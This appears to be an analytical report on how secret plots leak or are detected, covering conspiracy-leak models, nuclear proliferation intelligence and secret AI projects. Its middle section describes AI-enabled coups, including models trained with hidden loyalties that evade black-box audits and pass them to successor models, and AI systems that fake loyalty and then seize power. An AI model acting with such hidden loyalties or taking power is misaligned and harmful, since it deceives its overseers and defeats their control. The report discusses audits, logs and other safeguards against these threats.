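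Hagen also discusses an objection from another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst reported fraud at the FBI laboratory that he had taken no part in, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the health service. Hagen adds that they did at least work inside the institutions. The risk of a leak therefore depends on how many people are in a position to find out, which can be much larger than the number of plotters, or much smaller than the number of people working on a project if most of them don't know what it is for.

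The formula treats each person's decision to talk as independent of everyone else's, but real conspirators often have the same reasons to talk or keep quiet. Grimes's average doesn't account for the possibility that a failed promotion round turns several officers against a plot in the same week, or that five brothers all stay loyal to each other for life.

A leak doesn't always expose a secret. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for years before the public took notice. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI, who ignored them. Gorbachev did little with the warning of a coup he received in June 1991.

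Grimes also had to correct his equations for groups whose size changes. In the original equations, the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed could fall as its members died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out within days in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, and Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the faulty equations. The results for groups of constant size, including the table above, did not change. A critic in the online magazine Little Atoms thought that the main conclusion still made sense but that everybody already knew large conspiracies were hard to hide.

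The correction left another flaw in the formula. It treats the chance of at least one leak per year as a rate, but a chance can't exceed one, so even a conspiracy of a billion people would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counts in weeks instead, and finds that a conspiracy of about 887,000 drug company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. With almost the same leak rate, the yearly version gives just over three years. For a group small enough to plan a coup, counting in weeks instead of years makes almost no difference.

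Coup plots probably leak much faster than any of Grimes's cases, because an officer who betrays a coup may earn a promotion and security services look for plots all the time. Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders. For 100 officers plotting for three months, his rates give a chance of exposure between 0.01% and 0.6%. For one such plot in four to leak, the yearly rate per person would have to be about 1.1%, some 2,700 times his lowest estimate. His formula helps show how risk grows with the size of a group, but its percentages aren't reliable enough for forecasting.

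### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, employed about 129,000 people at its peak. Grimes's lowest rate gives a group of that size a 71% chance of exposure within three years. Yet most Americans first heard of the bomb when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945. That outcome is consistent with the formula, which implies a 29% chance of the secret lasting three years.

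The number of leaks is more informative. The project's own records list more than 1,500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. With 129,000 people over three years, that is about four leaks per thousand people per year, nearly a thousand times Grimes's lowest rate. But none of them told the public what the project was for. Most workers knew only about their own jobs, so a remark about long shifts at a Tennessee plant didn't reveal that the project was building an atomic bomb. Wartime censorship also made it harder for such remarks to reach a newspaper.

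Several Soviet agents and sympathizers, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were inside the project despite its security officers' efforts to catch spies. One security agent spent more than two years undercover as a hotel clerk. The Soviet government was reading about the bomb while most of the people building it still didn't know what it was. Yet the project's internal history claimed in 1944 that its security efforts had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out.

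A secret leaked to a rival's spies can stay hidden from everyone else. The spy wants to avoid prison and the rival wants to keep its source, so neither has reason to tell the public. Grimes's rate is based on whistleblowers who went public, so it can't show how often this happens. The security officers made a different mistake by treating the spies they had caught as representative of those they hadn't.

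A secret that leaks to a rival may still not reach the intended victim. A foreign intelligence service may know who is planning a coup, and even the date, but decide to say nothing, as the US government reportedly did before the Wagner mutiny of 2023.

### How AI could reduce the number of accomplices

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out his orders afterwards. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, the researcher Tom Davidson draws on Singh's work to explain that a tenth of the army may be enough if the rest believe the coup has already succeeded. But that is still a lot of people, and any of them might refuse to take part or inform on the others.

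Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove much of this need for people. (Forethought researches the effects of advanced AI.) They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and describe three ways AI could help them.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first if the two conflict. A president could then give the robots an illegal order without having to persuade any human soldiers.

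The loyalty could also be hidden. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a *secret loyalty* when someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or group without disclosing it. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually an army buys military systems built by these models, and in principle no person other than the chief executive would need to know about the loyalty.

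Finally, a small group could avoid recruiting specialists if it had exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Forethought notes that building a private army is hard to hide because it takes many people a long time, and argues that automated research and manufacturing could let a group build one quickly and covertly. Factories would still leave physical traces, such as power use and deliveries, as large AI projects do.

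*Illustration 9: fewer accomplices.* Suppose each person in a plot has an independent 1% chance of informing on it before it begins. With 200 accomplices, the chance that at least one informs is 87%. If AI systems replace all but three of them, it falls to 3%. Now suppose that 50 employees at the company supplying the AI could also notice the plot, and that each has the same 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of a warning then rises to 41%. None of the 50 is part of the plot, but like Whitehurst and Buxtun, they can report what they find out.

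### What is possible now

In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors wrote that all three risks depended on AI much more capable than the systems of the time. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. However capable AI becomes, their scenarios also require governments and armies to replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI, and any human soldiers who remain could inform on a plot. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that current policy requires a human in the loop in the most sensitive military uses, though it expects people to delegate more as the systems become faster and more reliable.

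In 2025 Forethought called the deception that developers could train into AI systems basic and easy to discover. Newer work qualifies that description. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that these loyalties evade *black-box auditing*. In such an audit, the auditor can question a model but can't look inside it or at its training data. Questioning a model therefore isn't enough to clear it of a hidden loyalty. But the result doesn't show that someone could plant one in a leading company's main model without colleagues noticing, which Forethought thought would be very difficult in 2025.

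Kwon and colleagues also cite a widely used model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model on the market can favor one person, whatever the reason, though it is a poor example of concealment because outsiders noticed.

AI companies already have a milder form of exclusive access, because they use new models internally for months before releasing them. When Forethought published its analysis, companies had no obligation to disclose what those models could do. But many employees could use the models, so knowledge of their capabilities was shared across the workforce. Forethought expects that to change if companies restrict their most dangerous systems to a few senior people and replace researchers with AI. If it is right, the number of potential whistleblowers would fall just as the systems became useful for a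 coup.

### Logs, audits and employees

Plotters may leave more records when they use AI than when they rely on human accomplices. A general can sound out a colonel in person without leaving a record, but a chief executive who wants an AI system to plant a hidden loyalty has to instruct it, and the company's computers can store the instruction. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes hidden loyalties easier to catch than AI systems that develop harmful goals. Investigators could search the conversations between people and AI systems instead of everything the systems produce.

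Logs help only if the plotter can't switch them off or choose who reads them. Forethought expects some executives to demand unmonitored access, perhaps arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risks. It recommends security measures that apply to even the most senior insiders, and reviews that compare what people did with what their jobs require. Reviewers have to look for patterns as well as single requests, because much of the preparation for a power grab can look like ordinary lobbying or security research. If another AI system does the reviewing, it could also be secretly loyal to the plotter. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a secretly loyal system used in intelligence work might overlook evidence against the person it serves.

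Audits could look for the loyalty. Forethought wants independent auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced it, and that code's change history. A company could also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and use it to check later that the model hasn't changed. That would catch tampering after training, but not a loyalty planted during training, because the fingerprint would still match.

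Auditing AI has one big advantage over questioning soldiers. One soldier's loyalty reveals little about another's, but thousands of copies of one model all share any hidden loyalty, so an auditor who finds it in one copy has found it in all of them. The LessWrong post adds that there are only so many people an AI system might plausibly be serving, so auditors could test for each of them, and that they could use one company's models to check another's. But a test that misses a hidden loyalty in one copy will usually miss it in all of them, so testing more copies adds little.

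Records of computing use are a weaker clue. Forethought recommends telling trusted outsiders who uses the most powerful systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. A large unexplained project would stand out in such records, but a hidden loyalty might not, because someone could add it during a training run the company was going to do anyway.

Employees may therefore remain the best source of warning as long as companies need them. They can notice that an executive has moved his work onto a private system or taken auditors off a project, even if they never see the instruction. Forethought also proposes training AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A plotter with an AI workforce would then risk being reported by it, much as he would by human accomplices, unless he could use a version without that training.

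### How seriously to take the forecast

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk of AI-enabled coups "alarmingly high" and believe that good precautions could make it very low. They base this opinion on how they expect the technology to develop, because there are no records of past AI-enabled coups to provide a base rate. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have been well protected against military coups, but less so against leaders who gradually dismantle the limits on their own power. He thinks AI makes the second kind of power grab "a fair bit more plausible".

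The authors worry most about a single AI project getting far ahead of its competitors and about armies making wide use of fully autonomous weapons. They also think that merging a country's AI projects into one government program could greatly increase the danger. A forecaster could treat all of these as warning signs, along with a leader's demand that AI systems obey him personally. Like the predictors in a coup model, they would indicate risk without being evidence of a plot.

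One objection is that the plot would still need many people in its early stages. Before a president could command an army of robots, officials would have to buy them, engineers would have to build them, and legislators would probably have to fund them. Some of these people would ask whom the robots obey. The authors also expect this scrutiny, but think a war or other emergency could weaken it, and ambitious leaders could present personal control as a normal part of the chain of command. Hundreds of people might then know the relevant facts without seeing them as preparation for a coup.

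Rivals could also detect what the plotter's own auditors miss. If several companies have AI of similar quality, each can examine the others' systems, and an army can buy from more than one of them. Forethought agrees that this would help, and in its worst scenarios, one project is far ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that US agencies have every incentive to catch a model that favors its developer or a foreign power. Those agencies would have much less incentive to look for a model that favored the president they work for.

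A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Forethought considers the possibility that the systems only pretend to be loyal, help him seize power, and then take it for themselves. Human accomplices may betray him too, but he can judge their motives from long experience of people, so a cautious general might prefer to rely on officers he has known for years.

If the technology does develop as the authors expect, there could be very little time to warn of a specific coup. A leader whose loyal systems were already in place could order them to act on the day he made up his mind, with no recruits to report him beforehand. He might not even have intended a coup when he acquired them, since the authors suspect that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. An auditor could still discover a hidden loyalty years earlier, but that would show only whom the systems served,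 not when he would use them or whether he ever would.

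## How well have intelligence services foreseen secret nuclear weapons programs?

Outsiders have much longer to notice a secret nuclear weapons program than a coup plot, because the program usually takes years. It also needs a plant that makes *fissile material*, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Intelligence services have forecast such programs since the 1940s, and governments have declassified enough of these forecasts for researchers to score them.

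An analyst watching a foreign nuclear program may have to judge whether the government wants a bomb, whether and how soon it could build one, where the facilities are, and when it will test. The analyst can be right about one of these and wrong about another. In the early 1970s, US and British analysts knew that India could build a nuclear explosive, but they gave no warning of its first test in 1974.

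### How often US analysts were right

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) scored close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80% of the testable ones were correct. An assessment counted as correct if analysts had put the chance of an event above 50% and it happened within the period they gave (usually ten years), or below 50% and it didn't. Another 54 assessments were too vague to test because they used words such as "could" or "might" (Miller, *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*).

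A forecaster might score well on such a test by always predicting that no country will build a bomb. The appendix gives separate accuracy figures for predictions that a country would move toward nuclear weapons and predictions that it would hold back. The counts below are calculated from those figures.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a move toward the bomb, correctly | 14 | 43 |
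| Predicted a move toward the bomb, wrongly | 18 | 8 |
| Predicted restraint, correctly | 7 | 92 |
| Predicted restraint, wrongly | 4 | 13 |
| Share of all predictions that were correct | 49% | 87% |
| Share correct if analysts had always predicted restraint | 58% | 64% |

Of the 156 correct predictions, 99 were about countries that held back. Someone who always predicted restraint would have been right in 125 of the 199 cases, or 63%. The analysts were right in 78%, but their entire advantage over that strategy came from the 1960s. In 1957 and 1958, they would have done better by always predicting restraint.

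The change is even clearer in likelihood ratios. In the 1950s, analysts predicted a move toward the bomb in 78% of the cases where one followed and in 72% of the cases where none did, so their predictions had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and were almost worthless. By the 1960s the ratio was nearly 10. Analysts were raising far fewer false alarms. They had not simply become more reluctant to predict a move toward the bomb, because they still caught 77% of the real cases.

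Most of the early false alarms were about rich countries friendly to the United States, such as Canada, Sweden and West Germany, which could have built a bomb but didn't. Later analysts paid more attention to why a government might hold back, such as the likely Soviet reaction and opposition at home in West Germany's case. Miller concludes that forecasts improved because analysts learned from their early failures. Satellites are a less likely explanation, because the first US photographic satellites concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the forecasts improved mainly for allies.

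The 199 predictions amount to fewer than 199 independent tests. Twenty are about Japan and twenty about West Germany, and an analyst who judged Japan correctly in 1960 would probably have done so again in 1961. But a similar estimate from 1974 was 89% correct, which suggests that the improvement lasted.

With a usual window of ten years, even the correct predictions were only strategic warning.

### Did analysts exaggerate the danger?

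Other researchers have been more critical. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of work that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, examines 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that the United States overestimated programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly because existing policy influenced the analysis. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that by 2010 Montgomery had counted overestimates in nine of the 16 countries.

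The political scientist Alexander Bollfrass came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, he calculated that US and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. West and East German services were wrong in about half of their estimates.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Montgomery gave one verdict per country and looked only at countries that had tried to get the bomb, so a correct judgment that Norway wasn't trying could not improve the score. Bollfrass counted individual estimates, so a service could earn many points for being right about the same country year after year. Analysts can also be right that a program exists but expect a weapon too soon.

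Judgments about secret programs can also change. Montgomery listed North Korea among the overestimates, and in 2010 he doubted American claims about its uranium enrichment. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb have mostly been too high. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 new states might have it within a decade (Knox and Squassoni 2021). In the same year, the US Defense Department predicted eight more, for a total of twelve. There are nine nuclear powers today. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) found that most projections since the start of the Cold War were too pessimistic, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence services. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of forecasts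 made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would go nuclear.

Statistical models of nuclear proliferation have fewer cases to learn from than models of coups. Only about 25 states have ever tried to build a bomb, while that many coups and coup attempts occur worldwide in little more than two years. Montgomery and Sagan (2009) add in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that researchers often can't say when a program began or ended, and rarely check whether different dates would change their findings. India, for example, started work on nuclear explosives in 1964, stopped, resumed in 1972, exploded a device in 1974 and decided to build an arsenal only in 1989. If a model dates the program to 1964, China's first test that year will probably appear to be the cause, while a start date of 1989 will give more weight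 to Pakistan.

Montgomery and Sagan also object that the models leave out hard-to-measure influences such as prestige and the power of a country's nuclear officials. They warn against rushing to apply the results to policy. Miller did check his scores against a second list of dates, and the share of correct assessments fell only to 75%.

### More information did not settle what India and Argentina wanted

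Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, compared how the United States, Britain and West Germany assessed the nuclear capabilities and intentions of India and Argentina from the 1960s through the 1980s. He used only finished assessments written for senior decision-makers. All three countries usually described existing capabilities accurately, and they did so better when they knew more about a program's infrastructure. But having more information about a government's intentions did not reliably improve their judgments of those intentions.

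In 1978 Argentina began a secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. None of the three services' assessments mentioned the plant before Argentina announced it in 1983, though the CIA later claimed to have known about it since 1981. According to a former Argentine official, an American attaché had asked to visit after seeing satellite images, and his hosts camouflaged everything and gave him a false tour.

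Yet British and American analysts were broadly right that Argentina was not pursuing a bomb. Bollfrass thinks its leaders probably built the Pilcaniyeu plant out of nationalism and a wish for nuclear independence, and probably meant to use the uranium for naval propulsion. An analyst who had discovered the plant might reasonably have taken it as strong evidence of a weapons program and made a worse forecast.

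Analysts had plenty to read about India because it was a democracy that did not hide its nuclear facilities. In 1985 West German intelligence picked up an unconfirmed report that Indian leaders had ordered work on a thermonuclear weapon. India's nuclear scientists wanted permission to build weapons, but Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was opposed and may have set up a review committee to stall them. A source among the scientists could have reported their plans accurately and still misled anyone trying to predict what the government would do.

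Sometimes intelligence services can't discover a government's decision to build a nuclear weapon because the government hasn't decided yet. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a strategy called *hedging*, in which a government builds up nuclear technology under a civilian program and puts off deciding whether to make a weapon. India did something like this for much of the 1960s and 1970s.

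Countries' public commitments, or their refusal to make them, helped analysts somewhat. India and Argentina both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons, and those refusals were a good reason to keep watching them. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also supplied facts that spies would have found hard to collect. But promises were less reliable than inspections, as India's first nuclear test showed.

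### Test dates

Analysts have done worst on the fourth question. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that after the Second World War, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that it would take 20 years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The historian Vince Houghton, as summarized by Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, argues that American nuclear intelligence had worked well against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and that the effort against the Soviet Union lacked this central control. Groves's 20-year prediction suggests that central control would not have been enough.

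An essay from the Jewish Policy Center, a US advocacy group, claims that American intelligence has never accurately predicted when a hostile state would go nuclear. China comes closest to being an exception. In August 1964, US analysts studying satellite photographs concluded that a test site in the Chinese desert could be ready in about two months. They still expected no test before the end of the year, because they thought China lacked enough fissile material. They were looking for plutonium, but China had enriched uranium. In late September the US secretary of state announced that a test might come soon. China carried it out on 16 October, at least ten weeks earlier than the analysts had forecast in August.

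In 1969 British intelligence promised its government six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere and longer warning of a full-scale underground test. The analysts added that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice and probably hide the preparations for some time. India's underground explosion in May 1974, which it called peaceful, arguably fell under that exception, so anyone who remembered only the promised warning times would have been falsely reassured.

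In August 1972, American analysts judged the chances of an Indian nuclear test in the next several years to be roughly even, and predicted that India would call it a peaceful explosion. India did later carry out a test and describe it that way. But even odds spread over four years come to only about 0.3% a week, and the analysts thought India could go from decision to explosion in as little as a few days.

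US and British analysts erred mainly in assuming that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Indian officials had openly argued that a peaceful underground explosion would not break their agreements. Bollfrass found that British analysts did consider that India might evade the rules, but that they removed this judgment before sharing the assessment with their allies.

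The US review after India's nuclear test blamed the failure to foresee it on low priority and poor communication. A few reports had pointed toward a test, but analysts paid them little attention and the people collecting intelligence did not follow them up. Each group of collectors tended to assume that another was responsible for finding hard evidence. Afterwards the analysts overcorrected and expected India to build an arsenal much sooner than it did.

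*India, 1998.* India's next tests surprised Washington because India had learned how to hide its preparations from US satellites. In late 1995, the satellites had spotted test preparations at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India called off the test. The Indian team then knew which activities had given it away. Before the tests of May 1998, it worked mainly at night, put heavy equipment back in its usual place by morning, and covered cables with sand and vegetation.

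The 1995 warning had delayed a test by more than two years, but it also made the next one harder to detect. The party that took office in India in 1998 had publicly promised to make the country an open nuclear power. Analysts gave this promise too little weight, partly because Indian officials had reassured the United States and partly because the analysts expected India to weigh the consequences as Americans would.

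### Iraq, missed in 1991 and imagined in 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center and checked the material that Iraq had declared. They did not check other buildings, where Iraq was working on a bomb. Iraq was also enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as wasteful. Few analysts were looking for it. The US-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the war began, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

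The search had failed because its designers expected a different kind of program. Allison and Herzog explain that the discovery led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors look more widely in countries that accept it.

In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. But investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and had not tried to rebuild it.

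One important piece of evidence was a shipment of aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought Iraq wanted for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were more suitable for artillery rockets. Analysts might have given the tubes less weight if they had not already been convinced that Iraq was hiding something.

They had reasons to think so. Bollfrass notes that Iraq had misled IAEA inspectors before and was not cooperating properly with them in 2002. But he also notes that Iraq was being deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran, which a government may do even if it has no bomb.

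*Illustration 10: an evasive government.* An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has a secret program. The state obstructs inspectors, as 90% of states with such a program would. If only 10% of states without one would do the same, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 79%. But if the state wants to bluff an enemy, and so has a 60% chance of obstructing inspectors even without a program, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 39%.

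Analysts who assume deception can also hold on to a false belief despite later evidence. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 200 nuclear inspections before the invasion, and found no sign of a revived program. An analyst who thought Iraq was good at hiding things could justifiably give this result less weight, but could not justifiably count it as further evidence of deception.

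The journalist Gareth Porter puts more of the blame on politics, arguing that a policy climate in which officials took active weapons programs for granted distorted the 2002 estimate. The two explanations are compatible, because officials who are sure of the answer will rarely ask analysts to consider why an innocent government might behave suspiciously. The failure of 1991 probably contributed too, because a service that has missed one hidden program has good reason to suspect another. Betts warned in 1978 that correcting one kind of error tends to produce the opposite kind.

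### How outsiders found sites in Syria and Iran

In 2007 Israel showed the US government photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. They revealed a nearly finished reactor similar to the one that North Korea used to make plutonium. The Jewish Policy Center says the Bush administration was blindsided. American satellites had photographed the building, but its builders had put a plain outer shell around the reactor, hidden the cooling pipes and left the site without obvious defenses.

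Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian reactor in September 2007, before it started operating. Even with photographs from inside the building, US intelligence had high confidence only that it was a reactor. It had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because it had not found a plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel.

Outsiders also learned of Iran's two best-known enrichment plants before the plants began operating. An exiled opposition group revealed the site at Natanz in August 2002, though it may have got the information from a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors visited in February 2003 and found centrifuges, but the plant was unfinished. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another plant, which turned out to be inside a mountain at Fordow. Days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been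 watching it for years. US officials believed that Iran had declared the plant because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret. Fordow began enriching uranium more than two years after the announcement.

These are clear successes. The governments involved have not published a full account of their methods, but photographs from inside, informants and construction work seem to have mattered more than anything a running plant gives off. Because of the selection effect, these cases can't show how often such searches succeed.

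### Why centrifuge plants are hard to detect

The Al-Kibar reactor needed a river for cooling, but a centrifuge plant needs much less from its surroundings. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the slightly heavier atoms move outward, and operators draw off the gas that is richer in the lighter uranium-235 they need. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so they pass it through many.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, argues that a centrifuge plant large enough to supply a weapons program could fit into an ordinary-looking building. It would use little electricity and release too little heat or uranium to be detected reliably from a distance. He adds that many countries could build basic centrifuges from decades-old designs without buying many export-controlled goods. If he is right, governments cannot rely on satellites or export records to reveal a determined state's program,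 and would do better to concentrate on why states want the bomb.

*Illustration 11: the electricity bill.* Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 of them. Gaseous diffusion, the method that the United States relied on for most of the Cold War, uses roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit. A plant making one bomb's worth a year would therefore draw about 1.4 megawatts on average. Centrifuges that use 100 kilowatt-hours per unit would draw about 60 kilowatts, which is less than many supermarkets use. (Large AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts.)

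Allison and Herzog are more optimistic about detecting fissile material production. They write that enrichment and plutonium extraction produce detectable emissions or need large, visible facilities. The final stage of assembling a weapon is harder to see because it can take place in small laboratories, so inspectors have long concentrated on the material. Their description fits a diffusion plant or a reactor better than a small centrifuge plant.

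The discovery of Natanz and Fordow doesn't refute Kemp, because nobody is known to have found either site by detecting emissions from centrifuges. The centrifuge hall that American scientists saw in 2010 at Yongbyon, North Korea's most closely watched nuclear site, supports him more directly. Their hosts said they had begun building it only the year before, and no government had publicly identified it before the scientists' visit.

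Even secret nuclear programs have to buy materials and employ people, which can expose them. In the early 2000s, British and American intelligence penetrated the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and exposed Libya's program. But the same services had watched Khan import parts for Pakistan in earlier decades and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Bollfrass reports in Good Authority that assessments were typically less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports, although supply chains should have made those programs easier to track.

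Allison and Herzog expect technology to help both the states hiding nuclear programs and the agencies looking for them. AI systems could replace some of the experts a program needs, and 3D printing could reduce suspicious purchases, while better satellites and AI analysis of images and trade records could make programs easier to detect. They think the tools for hiding may improve faster, because companies develop many of them for other customers, whereas inspection agencies usually get new powers only after a crisis. Their model starts with assumed strengths of 50 for detection and 20 for concealment, and they present it as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast.

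### What inspectors can and cannot account for in Iran

Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States later joined. The inspectors have still not seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that the bombing also targeted.

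Before the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors visited the country's facilities almost daily and could state the size of its uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites, and the United States and Israel began another war against it in February 2026. The Business Times reports in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* that inspectors can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material from peaceful use. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant twice in the three months before the November report.

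The 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60% matter most. Weapons usually require about 90%, and by the IAEA's measure this uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Getting from natural uranium to 60% takes roughly 99% of the work, so the last step would need a much smaller plant than the one in Illustration 11, with even weaker signatures.

In June 2026, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi described a "widespread impression" that Iran's uranium was still near the Isfahan plant, where it had been before the 2025 attacks (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Satellite images have also shown vehicles moving near the tunnels (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*). On their own, these images are weak evidence of where the uranium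 is, because trucks outside a tunnel could be moving uranium, clearing rubble or delivering food.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its sites, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. A government with a secret program would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared their reports would help an enemy choose targets. Military action had followed IAEA findings twice within 18 months. As with Iraq in 2002, an analyst who ignores this fear will give the refusal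 too high a likelihood ratio.

The intentions of Iran's leaders are harder to judge. In March 2025, when inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had, US intelligence assessed that it was not building a nuclear weapon. Two wars since then have destroyed much of the capability the assessment described and may have changed the leaders' intentions. The US State Department is now offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. If Iran has moved some of the uranium to a small undeclared plant, an informant is probably more likely than a satellite to reveal it.

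## Could a secret AI project or training run be found?

An organization that wanted to train a powerful AI system in secret would need thousands of specialized chips running for months. That many chips need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to overlook, unlike the uranium that inspectors have lost track of in Iran, which would fit in a small room. But someone who finds the building still can't see what the chips are computing or how capable the resulting system is.

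Whether outsiders could find a secret AI project depends on which part of it is secret. A government might hide an entire data center. A company might hide a training run inside a publicly known data center, or announce the training run but conceal what the finished model can do. Satellite images and sales records help outsiders find a hidden data center, but they are little help in finding a hidden training run and almost no help in finding a hidden capability.

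Researchers usually measure AI computing capacity, or *compute*, in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, converts other chips by adding up their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic and dividing by the H100's, which is about 2,000 trillion operations a second (*Methodology*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading data centers of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents and forecast 1.4 million for the largest one in 2026.

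### How the traces fade as a site shrinks

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs cooling in proportion to its power. Epoch AI identifies data centers in satellite images by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A factory may have any one of these, but few buildings other than data centers have all three.

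*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates the power use and floor area that could reveal a smaller AI site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and would fit into 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field.

| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 100 kilowatts |
| Typical cooling | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
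| US commercial buildings with similar equipment | 3% of those up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower | 3% have central chillers | 43% |
| Data centers worldwide with at least this much power | 335 to 1,325 | Somewhere between the other two figures | 10,000 to 30,000 |

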